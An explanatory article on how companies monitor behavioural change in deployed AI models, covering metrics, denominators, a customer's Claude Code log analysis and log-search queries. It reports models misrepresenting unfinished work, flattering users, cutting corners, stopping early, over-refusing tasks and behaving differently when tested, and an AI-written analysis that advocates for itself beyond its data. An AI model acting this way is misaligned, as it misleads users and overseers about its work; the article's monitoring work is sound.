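# Tracking behavioural change in deployed AI models with dashboards and log searches

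## Why a deployed model's behaviour changes, and who can see it

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep measuring their models' behaviour after release. They count how often a model refuses a request, flatters the user, gets a fact wrong, or reports a coding job as finished when it is not. Staff follow these counts on dashboards, which are pages of charts updated daily, and search the stored conversations when a count changes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both test a model before release, but users bring many situations that the tests don't cover. A model also chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question well one day and badly the next even if nobody has changed the model.

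When the counts shift for longer than a day or two, the cause is often something other than the obvious one, a new model from the company. A model's name refers to the whole deployed system, and the model is only one part of it.

### What a user reaches under one model name

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Given the text so far, they determine a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Sampling settings control how the software draws a token from those probabilities. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a setting that limits the choice to the most likely tokens, up to the point where their probabilities add up to 0.99 or 0.999. A separate setting, reasoning effort, governs how long the model works on a problem before it answers. More effort generally improves the answer but makes the user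 wait longer.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Anthropic's apps all use one, and Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the company revises it periodically. Those revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Two people using Claude on the same afternoon, one in the app and one through a bank's website, may therefore be using the same model weights with quite different instructions.

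The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. In a coding product such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the harness determines which files the model can open and how much of its earlier reasoning it gets back on each turn. The last part is the servers that run the model. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, each of which needs its own optimisations, and says it aims to give users the same quality on all three.

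Even the weights can vary from one request to the next. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with an "autoswitcher", which passes each query to one of several models. Smaller AI systems called safety classifiers check each request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and block those that seem to involve cyberattacks, biology or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows customers how to have Claude Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests. Anthropic's apps do the same kind of switching for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

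### Five sources of change

A change that users notice can come from any of these parts, or from the users themselves. The documented cases fall under five heads.

- New weights: in April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a newly trained version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts.
- New instructions: in April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that capped the length of replies, and the quality of the code fell, by the company's own account in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.
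- A harness change: a few weeks earlier, a bug in Claude Code had begun deleting the model's past reasoning on every turn of some sessions, which made it forgetful.
- A serving fault: in August 2025 a misconfiguration on some of Anthropic's servers put the odd Thai or Chinese word into answers to English questions.
- A change in the users or their tasks: OpenAI noticed in 2025 that people had taken to asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before.

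The distinction matters because different causes call for different responses. A company can withdraw new weights, delete an instruction or repair a server, but if the users have changed, there may be nothing to repair.

Some changes are hard to categorise. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explaining the day after GPT-5's launch that the model "seemed way dumber" because the autoswitcher had been out of action for part of the previous day. That was a serving fault, but to users it looked the same as a problem with the model's weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, the number of biology questions sent to the substitute model fell by about 85% in its own tests. To a nurse asking about lab results, the model would have seemed more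 capable, but the change was in the software around Fable 5, so it belongs with the harness changes.

Sources of change also overlap in time. OpenAI began rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o on a Thursday and finished on the Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst of the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with an edited system prompt, and the old weights again, so a weekly average would mix them all together.

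A change of weights may not cause a sudden jump in the chart. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit of mentioning goblins that grew over several model versions, with no collapse in a test score to mark its start. Users also adapt to a model as they get to know it, so a change in the model can change the questions they ask, and both changes then appear together on the chart.

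### Who can see what

The developer has by far the best view. It knows when it released each set of weights, edited each prompt and altered each server, and it holds the logs of requests and responses on its own services. But its staff can't always read those logs. Anthropic's internal privacy and security controls restrict how and when its engineers can open users' conversations, particularly those the user has not submitted as feedback. During the faults of 2025, these controls kept engineers from seeing the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The restrictions are a reasonable way to protect privacy, but they mean that having full logs often amounts to running automated counts over text that few people are allowed to read.

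The developer also sees only what passes through its own service. When a hospital builds a tool on a model, the developer may see the requests but never learn what the tool is for or whether the answers helped the doctors.

A business that buys access to a model knows its own customers, instructions and harness, and it can check whether a refund went through or code ran. But it sees only its own traffic and cannot inspect the weights or the servers. It should therefore keep the technical fields that come back with each answer. For Fable 5, these fields name the model that actually replied, give the reason the reply stopped, and record usage for each attempt. Bricken and colleagues warn that once a conversation has switched to Opus 4.8, later turns may go straight to Opus without any marker in the text of the reply, and only the usage record reliably shows this. A business that charts behaviour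 by the model it *requested* will attribute those answers to Fable.

Whether someone sees a change also depends on which product's traffic they monitor. The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 did not reach the API. A company running its own software on the API could have watched its charts all month and seen no decline, while programmers using Claude Code complained that Claude had become worse.

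An outsider, such as an academic or an independent tester, can only send prompts and study the responses. Outsiders control what they ask but know almost nothing about what produced the answer. They also can't learn how common a behaviour is among real users, because they never see those users' requests. With Fable 5, some outsiders could not easily tell which model they were grading, because a substitute model, Opus, gave some of the answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers and published a blended score. Vals AI, another tester, published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Evaluators on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks,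 and that the switch to Opus appeared in a separate log event, outside the response.

Better tools help somewhat. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software records which model served each reply, according to its documentation, *Fallbacks*. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman promised to make it clearer to ChatGPT users which model was answering them. Both remedies depend on the developer choosing to disclose that it has switched models.

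### Technical success and behavioural failure

Software companies have monitored their services for decades and have good tools for it. These tools track operational metrics such as latency (how long a response takes), the share of requests that end in an error, and cost. Behavioural metrics concern the content of the response, such as whether it was true, did what the user asked, or flattered the user.

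Suppose a customer of an online shop asks its AI assistant whether she can return headphones that she opened forty days ago. The shop's limit is thirty days, but the assistant replies, "Great question! Yes, you can return opened items within 60 days for a full refund." The reply took 1.2 seconds, cost a fraction of a cent and produced no error, so the operational dashboard shows no problem, even though the answer is false and will lead to a dispute with the customer.

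Refusals raise the same difficulty, and it is easy to miss. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the API returns the code 200, which web servers use to report success, and puts the word "refusal" in a separate field. A monitor that counts failed requests would record none of these refusals, even if the classifiers blocked every request from biologists.

Operational figures may improve as behaviour declines. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, argues that cost-saving measures such as cutting off long inputs, sending work to weaker models or reusing stored answers too freely can make a system less accurate without setting off an alert, and that users notice well before monitoring detects the problem. The paper classifies failures and does not measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible because shorter, less thorough answers are quicker and cheaper to produce.

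A metric designed to track a model's behaviour can give false reassurance, which means that it stays steady or improves while the behaviour gets worse. Suppose a company counts refusals by searching for the words "I can't help with that", and a new version of the model declines by changing the subject. The refusal count drops, but users get less help than before. This is more troublesome than a falling latency chart, which misleads only people who take it for a measure of quality.

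### Production traffic and fixed test sets

Production traffic, which is the real requests users send to a deployed model and the model's responses, is one of two kinds of evidence about whether behaviour has changed. A company can use it to calculate a behaviour rate, which is the number of times a defined behaviour occurs divided by a stated count, such as the number of responses or users. A behaviour's prevalence is its true rate across all production traffic. A company that examines a sample of conversations can only estimate prevalence.

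Measurements of production traffic reflect what users experience, but they also change when users ask for different things. Suppose health questions make up a tenth of the traffic and coding requests the rest, and a model refuses 6% of health questions and 1% of coding requests. The overall refusal rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. If health questions grow to three tenths of the traffic, the rate becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 6% = 2.5%. The refusal rate has risen by two thirds, although the model hasn't changed. Coding and health are segments, which are parts of the traffic distinguished by a recorded property, and their shares of the traffic make up the traffic mix.

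A fixed test set is a collection of prompts that testers keep unchanged and run repeatedly, so a change in the answers cannot come from the prompts. It may still come from the weights, the instructions, the harness, the servers or chance. But the set covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

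Developers can use both kinds of evidence. So can businesses, for their own corner of the traffic. Outsiders have only the tests.

### The NIST survey of monitoring

The broadest account of the field's difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers, and sorts the findings into six categories of monitoring. It distinguishes gaps, which are areas that have had too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles.

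| Category | Question it answers | Gaps | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Systematic comparison of models; baselines and thresholds | Detecting drift; scarce reference answers; the overhead of long-term tracking |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Indirect costs beyond computing | Logs scattered over many machines |
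| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Feedback loops between people and AI; users' intentions, habits and characteristics; neglected usage data | The overhead of collecting and gauging user feedback |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | None specific to this category | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations | A complex policy landscape |
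| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Metrics for benefit to people; wide impacts that incident logs miss | Tracing the effects of openly released models |

The behaviours that dashboards track fall into more than one category. Factual errors belong under functionality, while workshop participants raised flattery under human factors. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this category.

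All the categories also lack trusted standards for methods and tools, direct visibility into the properties of models, and information sharing between organisations. Privacy makes sharing harder, because activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not lawfully share without consent. Promises to business customers can also rule out sharing. Removing names is not always enough, because timestamps and details of what someone did may still identify them.

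The survey collects opinions, mostly anonymous and recorded in the hosts' notes, and does not test any monitoring method. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before Anthropic published either of its accounts of declining quality. Even so, the missing baselines are a serious problem for anyone building a dashboard, because without a baseline and a threshold nobody can tell which changes in a metric call for action. Participants also raised the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is plentiful instead of where the answer is likely to be. Here, latency and cost data are plentiful, but participants were less sure what to measure instead. One complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

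## Choosing the behaviours and turning them into numbers

To measure a behaviour such as flattery, someone has to decide which responses count as flattery and what to divide the count by. Two sensible people can make these decisions differently and find opposite trends.

Operators track roughly seven kinds of behaviour. For each, a rise on the chart could mean that the model has changed, but it could also have other causes.

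| Family | A typical count | What a rise could mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Share of responses that decline a request | The model has become too cautious, or better at declining harmful requests | More users asking for forbidden things |
| Flattery | Share of responses with unearned praise or agreement | The model tells users what they want to hear | More users sharing drafts and plans |
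| Factual error | Share of claims that are false | The model invents more | Harder questions, or a broken search tool |
| Style and length | Words per response, or uses of a phrase | Training has left a new habit | A new instruction, or more requests for essays |
| Rule-breaking | Share of responses that break a stated rule | The model follows instructions less well | A longer rulebook, or more users trying to trick the model |
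| Agent conduct | Share of edits made to files the model hasn't read | The model cuts corners | Users pasting the file into the prompt |
| Users' reactions | Share of turns that users interrupt | The work has got worse | Users watching more closely |

### Deciding what counts

An overall refusal rate is hard to interpret because it combines refusals a company wants, such as declining to explain how to culture anthrax, with refusals it doesn't want, such as declining to explain the anthrax vaccine. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a safety metric called "not_unsafe", the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies forbid. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so an operator who tracks this metric also needs to track refusals of harmless requests.

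OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", which might answer a risky question in general terms but leave out the details that could do harm. A search for refusal phrases would miss many of these answers, so the charted refusal rate could drop at launch even if the model had not become more helpful.

To measure flattery, OpenAI ran early trials on live traffic and examined a random sample of responses. Flattery was 69% less common with GPT-5's faster model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The system card gives no absolute figures, so the rate among free users might have fallen from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. Flattery is also hard to define. Praise for a good essay isn't flattery, so if a judge marks all praise, the measured rate will rise whenever more good writers sign up.

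Response length is easy to count, but changes in it are hard to attribute to a cause. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. (A tool call is a request from the model to the harness to take an action, such as opening a file or running a command.) Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which is wordier than its predecessor, the same day. The two changes pushed the word count in opposite directions, so a length chart could have stayed level even though both the weights and the instructions changed.

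A text search can check whether a model follows some rules. For example, in one of OpenAI's tests, the system prompt forbids the model to say "access granted" unless a secret condition holds, and a user tries to trick the model into saying it. But a rule such as "be tactful with grieving customers" needs a reader's judgement, and different readers will disagree.

With agents, the count customers probably care about most is how often the model claims to have done work it hasn't done. OpenAI measured this by setting coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't overcome, such as missing hardware. Its older model o3 misrepresented what it had done or thought in 47% of responses, and GPT-5's reasoning model did so in 17%. OpenAI designed these tasks to go wrong, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary job ends in a false report.

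Stopping early is more contentious. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains the model to do this and regards it as a safety feature, but a programmer who has left an agent running overnight may see it as a failure. An operator has to decide which questions count as premature stopping, and the count will still rise if users bring harder tasks, even if the model hasn't changed.

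### Users' reactions

Users' reactions are cheap to collect because no judge has to score them. When Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code in March 2026, developers found that the program searches users' prompts for phrases such as "wtf" and "this sucks" and logs the matches as negative. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that the count appears on a dashboard. Alex Kim, a developer quoted in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, says Anthropic would use plain text matching for this because it costs almost nothing to run, whereas having a model read every prompt would be expensive.

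The phrase list misses polite users who give up quietly and counts users who are swearing at their own code, so the level of the chart means little. A jump straight after a release is more informative, because the list makes the same mistakes before and after, provided that the users are mostly the same.

The rate at which users interrupt a model can rise because they are becoming more skilled. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. It attributes the difference to beginners approving each action in advance, while experienced users let the model run and step in when something goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the model's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

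Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the model was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%). Perhaps half of the interruptions pointed to a problem, and in some of those the user had forgotten to mention something.

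Ratings have a worse record, since favourable reactions from trial users helped persuade OpenAI to release the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A written correction may come from another agent rather than the user. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) points out that when one agent starts another, the first agent's instructions can appear in the log as a user's message. A check of 100 messages from the study's most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, so the problem may be small, but it will grow if more people run agents that manage other agents.

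### Choosing the denominator

A count of errors can be divided by the number of claims, responses, conversations or users, and the choice can change which model looks better. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares models on prompts typical of real conversations. In it, 12.7% of o3's factual claims were wrong, slightly fewer than GPT-4o's 12.9%, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

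Length probably explains part of this, because o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8). If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, a response with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, the chance of at least one error is 9.6% for five claims and 18.3% for ten. A model that starts writing longer answers will therefore do worse per response even if each claim is as likely to be correct as before. The first OpenAI measure also includes minor errors and the second doesn't, so length may not explain all of the difference.

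The gap between users and messages can be much wider. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of distress when they use ChatGPT.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
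| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A user counts if even one of their conversations that week shows the sign. For emotional attachment, the rates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. If the affected users sent as many messages as everyone else, 0.03 ÷ 0.15, or a fifth, of their messages would show the sign. If they sent five times as many, it would be one in 25. The message rate is more useful for estimating how much text a detection system must find, and the user rate for estimating how many people may need help. OpenAI claimed 900 million weekly users in April 2026, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), and 0.15% of them would be 1.35 million people.

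The two figures in the suicide row can't be compared this way, because OpenAI counted only explicit signs for users but included implicit ones for messages. The figures therefore differ in definition as well as denominator. OpenAI also cautions that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly because these events are so rare.

All of these figures describe the users. To measure the model's behaviour, OpenAI used a third denominator, the number of responses in difficult conversations of this kind. It estimates that in live traffic, the rate of mental health responses that fell short of its guidelines dropped by 65% after an update to GPT-5. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Neither percentage measures how many distressed users received at least one bad reply, which would require a count per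 user.

A count per conversation suits behaviour that builds up slowly. OpenAI noted in 2026 that signs of risk can be spread over many messages that each look ordinary. A detector that checks messages one at a time may miss them. But longer conversations have more chances to go wrong, so the rate per conversation will rise if people simply talk for longer.

Rates per 1,000 tool calls are common for agents, whose sessions vary from a few seconds to several hours. However, the model influences how many calls a job takes. Suppose a user interrupts twice in a job that takes 200 tool calls, which makes 10 interruptions per 1,000. If a new version takes 400 calls for the same job and the user still interrupts twice, the rate halves, even though the model has only become less efficient. Sampling by tool call also over-represents long jobs. Anthropic accepts this for its API traffic because it has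 no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session.

### A programmer's analysis of his Claude Code logs

Customers made the most detailed public attempt to track an agent's behaviour. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, complained on the code-sharing site GitHub in spring 2026 that Claude Code had become much worse at complex work. Thenderlying analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from the programmer Ben Vanik's logs between 30 January and 1 April. It argues that Claude had begun to reason less before acting and was cutting corners as a result.

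A customer could do this because Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's computer. Vanik's analysis divides the record into a "good" period, a transition, a "degraded" period and a "late" one. Its three best-known metrics follow.

| Metric | Definition | Good (30 Jan–12 Feb) | Degraded (8–23 Mar) | Late (24 Mar–1 Apr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | Calls that read a file, divided by calls that edit one | 6.6 | 2.0 | – |
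| Edits without a prior read | Edits to a file that the model had not read in its "recent tool history", as a share of all edits | 6.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Interruptions | Times the user stopped the model mid-task, per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The idea behind the first two metrics is sound. A programmer who changes a file without reading it is likely to break something, and the analysis describes Claude inserting new code between a function and the comment that explained it. Both metrics are also objective and easy to collect, because the harness logs every read and edit and nobody has to judge the quality of the code.

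The labels are less sound. Reads per edit fell 71% within the "good" period, from 21.8 in the week of 26 January to 6.3 the week after. The headline fall, from 6.6 to 2.0, was about as steep. The 21.8 may be a fluke, because that week has only three days of data, but if it is real, the ratio can fall by two thirds while a demanding user remains happy with the work. Vanik couldn't look further back because Claude had deleted most of his January logs.

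A ratio can also fall because its denominator grows. Reads fell from 46.5% of all tool calls to 31.0%, while edits more than doubled, from 7.1% to 15.4%. On a log scale, the growth in edits accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the ratio of reads to edits. Edits may have grown because Claude was editing carelessly and then fixing its own mistakes, or because a project had moved from studying existing code to writing new code. The analysis doesn't compare similar tasks, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

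The baseline comes from a small sample. The good period had 72 unread edits, which were 6.2% of its edits, so it had about 1,160 edits in total, compared with about 14,900 in the degraded period. Based on the share of tool calls that were edits, the good period had around 16,000 tool calls and only about 15 interruptions, so one bad afternoon could have doubled the number of interruptions.

Vanik also changed how he worked during these weeks. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. After 8 March he went back to supervising single sessions. Someone watching one agent will see and stop more mistakes than someone with ten agents running unattended. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore reflect closer supervision, although Vanik would reply that he supervised more closely because the work had got worse.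 The scale-up is a poor explanation for the fall in reads per edit, which had already reached 2.8 by the week of 16 February.

Subagents could have affected the count of unread edits. These are agents that other agents start, often to do research, and by March they made 26% of requests. If a subagent reads a file and reports back, the main agent may edit the file without opening it. It is unclear from the definition whether the subagent's read counts, or how far back the "recent tool history" goes. In a long session, an early read might fall outside that history, so that a well-informed edit is counted as unread.

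Vanik built a detector that searched Claude's closing messages for phrases such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and forced the model to carry on when it found one. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, which is the most dramatic number in the analysis but also the weakest. He had added each phrase after an incident in which Claude tried to stop, so the list was bound to match the later period better, and the analysis doesn't describe running the finished list on the February messages. The phrases can also be innocent. For example, the detector treats "pre-existing" as an excuse, but some bugs in a project do predate the model's changes. The counts don't add up to 173 either, since they total 149 by category and 176 by date.

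Claude Opus 4.6, the model under suspicion, wrote the analysis. It ended with a plea to Anthropic to "give me back my ability to think", which is advocacy, and several of its inferences go further than the data. For example, it listed a fall in prompts per session, from 35.9 to 27.9, as a sign of decline, although a model that needed less help would produce the same fall. It also claimed that API requests grew 80-fold from February to March, but the February log can't be complete, because it has 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts and every prompt needs at least one request. Somebody other than the model should have recomputed the counts of reads and edits, although these problems don't make those counts wrong.

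### Cherny's reply and the faults Anthropic confirmed

Vanik blamed a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users, which Anthropic had rolled out between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, writing as bcherny on 6 April, replied that the setting changed only the display and had no effect on how much the model reasoned. He added that saved transcripts leave out the reasoning when the setting is on, so a model's analysis of them might wrongly indicate that no reasoning had taken place.

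If he is right, the match between the hidden reasoning and the decline was a coincidence. His point doesn't affect reads per edit, because the log includes tool calls whether or not it includes the reasoning. It also doesn't rebut Vanik's other evidence, which comes from the coded signature attached to each block of reasoning. The signature's length closely tracks the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.97 over 7,146 cases). Signature lengths suggest that the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, before Anthropic hid any reasoning.

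Cherny suggested two changes that could explain this. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model sets how long it reasons. On 3 March, Claude Code had lowered the default reasoning effort to medium. The March change can't have caused a decline in February, so the remaining candidates are adaptive thinking and the new model. Both arrived midway through Vanik's "good" period, so his baseline probably mixes two models.

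The timing also fits Vanik's theory poorly. He estimates that the typical block of reasoning was about 560 characters long in the first days of March and about 600 after 12 March. The amount of reasoning therefore barely changed around 8 March, when he says the collapse in quality began.

Anthropic later confirmed three faults in Claude Code. The lower effort setting ran from 4 March (a day later than Cherny's date) to 7 April, and the bug that deleted past reasoning ran from 26 March to 10 April. The limit on reply length began after 1 April, when Vanik's data end. The bug overlaps with the late period, when interruptions were at their highest. But reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the first full week to 3.2 in the week of 23 February and ended at 1.6, so about two thirds of the fall came before any of the confirmed faults began.

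Vanik was therefore right that something was wrong with Claude Code in March, but most of the change in his best-known metric came earlier and had some other cause. Adaptive thinking is still a possible cause. Replying to a different user, Cherny wrote that he had read five transcripts, all at high effort, and that Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. Anthropic's list of confirmed faults doesn't include this.

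### Writing the definition down

Many of the disputes over Vanik's numbers come from things that his definitions leave open. An operator can settle most of them in advance, in a page of text that accompanies the chart. It should contain:

- The behaviour in one sentence, with examples that count and near misses that don't. Some disagreement will remain: when OpenAI asked clinicians whether responses to distressed users were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.
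- The event in the numerator and the unit in the denominator, including whether three offences in one response count once or three times.
- Which traffic is eligible, and how to treat subagents, automated sessions and prompts that another model wrote.
- The period that each point on the chart covers, and how far back the detector looks.
- The exact phrase list, or the AI judge and its instructions, with a version number. OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones because its tools keep changing. An operator who still has the old logs can run the new detector over them and redraw the line.
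- The properties to record with each event, at least the model version, reasoning effort, harness version and system prompt.
- What a rise would mean and which rival explanations to check first. Somebody should write this before looking at the data, when nobody yet has a theory to defend.

For edits without a prior read, the core of the definition might be the share of edits to existing files where neither the agent nor any of its subagents had opened the file in the same session since it last changed. The measure would exclude files that the agent created in the session and files whose text the user pasted into the prompt. Two people who haven't discussed the definition can then test it by applying it to the same hundred sessions. If they get different numbers, the definition needs another rule.

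## Searching conversation logs for a change in behaviour

Staff can search the logs to count how often a behaviour occurs if they have a written definition of it. They also search when users complain about something nobody has defined yet, and must then work out a definition from what they find. OpenAI's discovery that ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins too often began with complaints about a different habit.

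### Five kinds of query

Queries differ in how much the analyst must know before starting. The table runs from the narrowest reach to the widest.

| Query | Finds | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact words and patterns | Wording the analyst already knows | Paraphrases, misspellings, other languages | Almost nothing |
| Filters on recorded fields | Events the software logs, such as a blocked request | Anything nobody chose to record | Almost nothing, if the field already exists |
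| Sequences of agent actions | Habits in the order of steps, such as editing before reading | The same habit carried out with other tools | Moderate, because software must first reassemble each session |
| Similarity of meaning | Paraphrases of an example | Behaviour that the topic of the text drowns out | One pass of a small model over every response |
| Automatic clustering | Patterns nobody has named | Rare behaviour | About $49 per 100,000 conversations in one published case |

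A search pattern can match a sentence's structure as well as its words. For example, an analyst can search for "not just" followed within ten words by "but", a construction that many readers associate with AI prose. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that a real distinction and an empty flourish can have the same grammatical form, so somebody still has to read the matches.

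Analysts can use recorded fields to find things that the text doesn't show and to check labels based on the text. For Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and labelled each by the kind of work. Anthropic then compared the labels with automatic records of lines added and deleted. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. This suggests that those labels are mostly accurate, but it doesn't measure how many coding sessions the model labelled as something else.

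Queries for sequences of events need careful definitions. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi investigated why its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model kept repeating tool calls. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi counted a repetition only if a single response contained two calls with the same tool name and the same arguments. This count excludes calls repeated on the next turn or with slightly different arguments.

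To search by meaning, an analyst supplies an example of the behaviour and gets back the responses closest to it. The search relies on embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that an embedding model produces from texts. Software can treat each list as a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The usual measure of closeness between two lists *a* and *b* is (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

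An embedding search ranks conversations by similarity, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off, and the count depends on that choice. The ranking can also reflect topic more than behaviour. A flattering reply about marathon training may be closer to a blunt reply on the same subject than to a flattering reply about poetry. It helps to have a model describe the assistant's conduct in a sentence and to embed that description instead of the conversation.

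### A query, line by line

Suppose an operator suspects that its assistant brings up goblins unprompted. Its database has a `responses` table with one row per response. This hypothetical PostgreSQL query counts mentions of goblins by week, model version and personality setting.

```sql
SELECT date_trunc('week', created_at) AS week,
       model_version,
       personality,
       count(*) AS responses,
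       count(*) FILTER (WHERE reply ILIKE '%goblin%') AS hits
FROM responses
WHERE created_at >= '2026-01-05'
  AND language = 'en'
  AND prompt NOT ILIKE '%goblin%'
GROUP BY week, model_version, personality
ORDER BY week;
```

- Line 1 replaces each response's date with the Monday of its week.
- Line 2 shows which model version wrote the response.
- Line 3 shows the personality the user had selected, which is the segment here.
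- Line 4 counts all the responses in the group. This is the denominator.
- Line 5 counts those that contain "goblin" in capitals or lower case. The percent signs stand for any text before and after the word. A reply with six goblins counts once.
- Line 6 names the table.
- Line 7 sets the start date, a Monday, so that the first week is complete.
- Line 8 keeps only English responses.
- Line 9 drops responses to messages that mention goblins, because a reply to a question about goblins has to mention them too.
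- Line 10 makes one row for each combination of week, version and personality.
- Line 11 puts the oldest week first.

Dividing `hits` by `responses` gives the behaviour rate. The query also counts "hobgoblin", and line 9 checks only the latest message, so the query keeps replies in conversations where the user mentioned goblins earlier. The version field can also show the same name for two different versions. On 25 September 2026, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro with a less repetitive version under the same name, so a query grouped by name alone would have combined both versions in that week's figure.

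### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. In response, OpenAI checked for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" and asked colleagues to add both words to the check. It showed that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

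The complaint was about tone and didn't point to mythical creatures. A word search found the habit only because one member of staff had happened to notice it, which is a good argument for letting employees add words to the list freely. OpenAI didn't find the numbers especially alarming and didn't pursue the matter further for several months.

With GPT-5.4, users and staff noticed many more mentions of creatures. This time OpenAI split production traffic by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's tone. The "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly.

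Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so they had 66.7 ÷ 2.5 = 26.7 times the average number of mentions per response. All other responses had 33.3 ÷ 97.5 = 0.34 times the average. A Nerdy response therefore had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as one from elsewhere. These figures count every mention, so a reply with five goblins counts five times, unlike in the query above. A third of all mentions still came from outside the Nerdy setting, so its instructions couldn't be the whole explanation.

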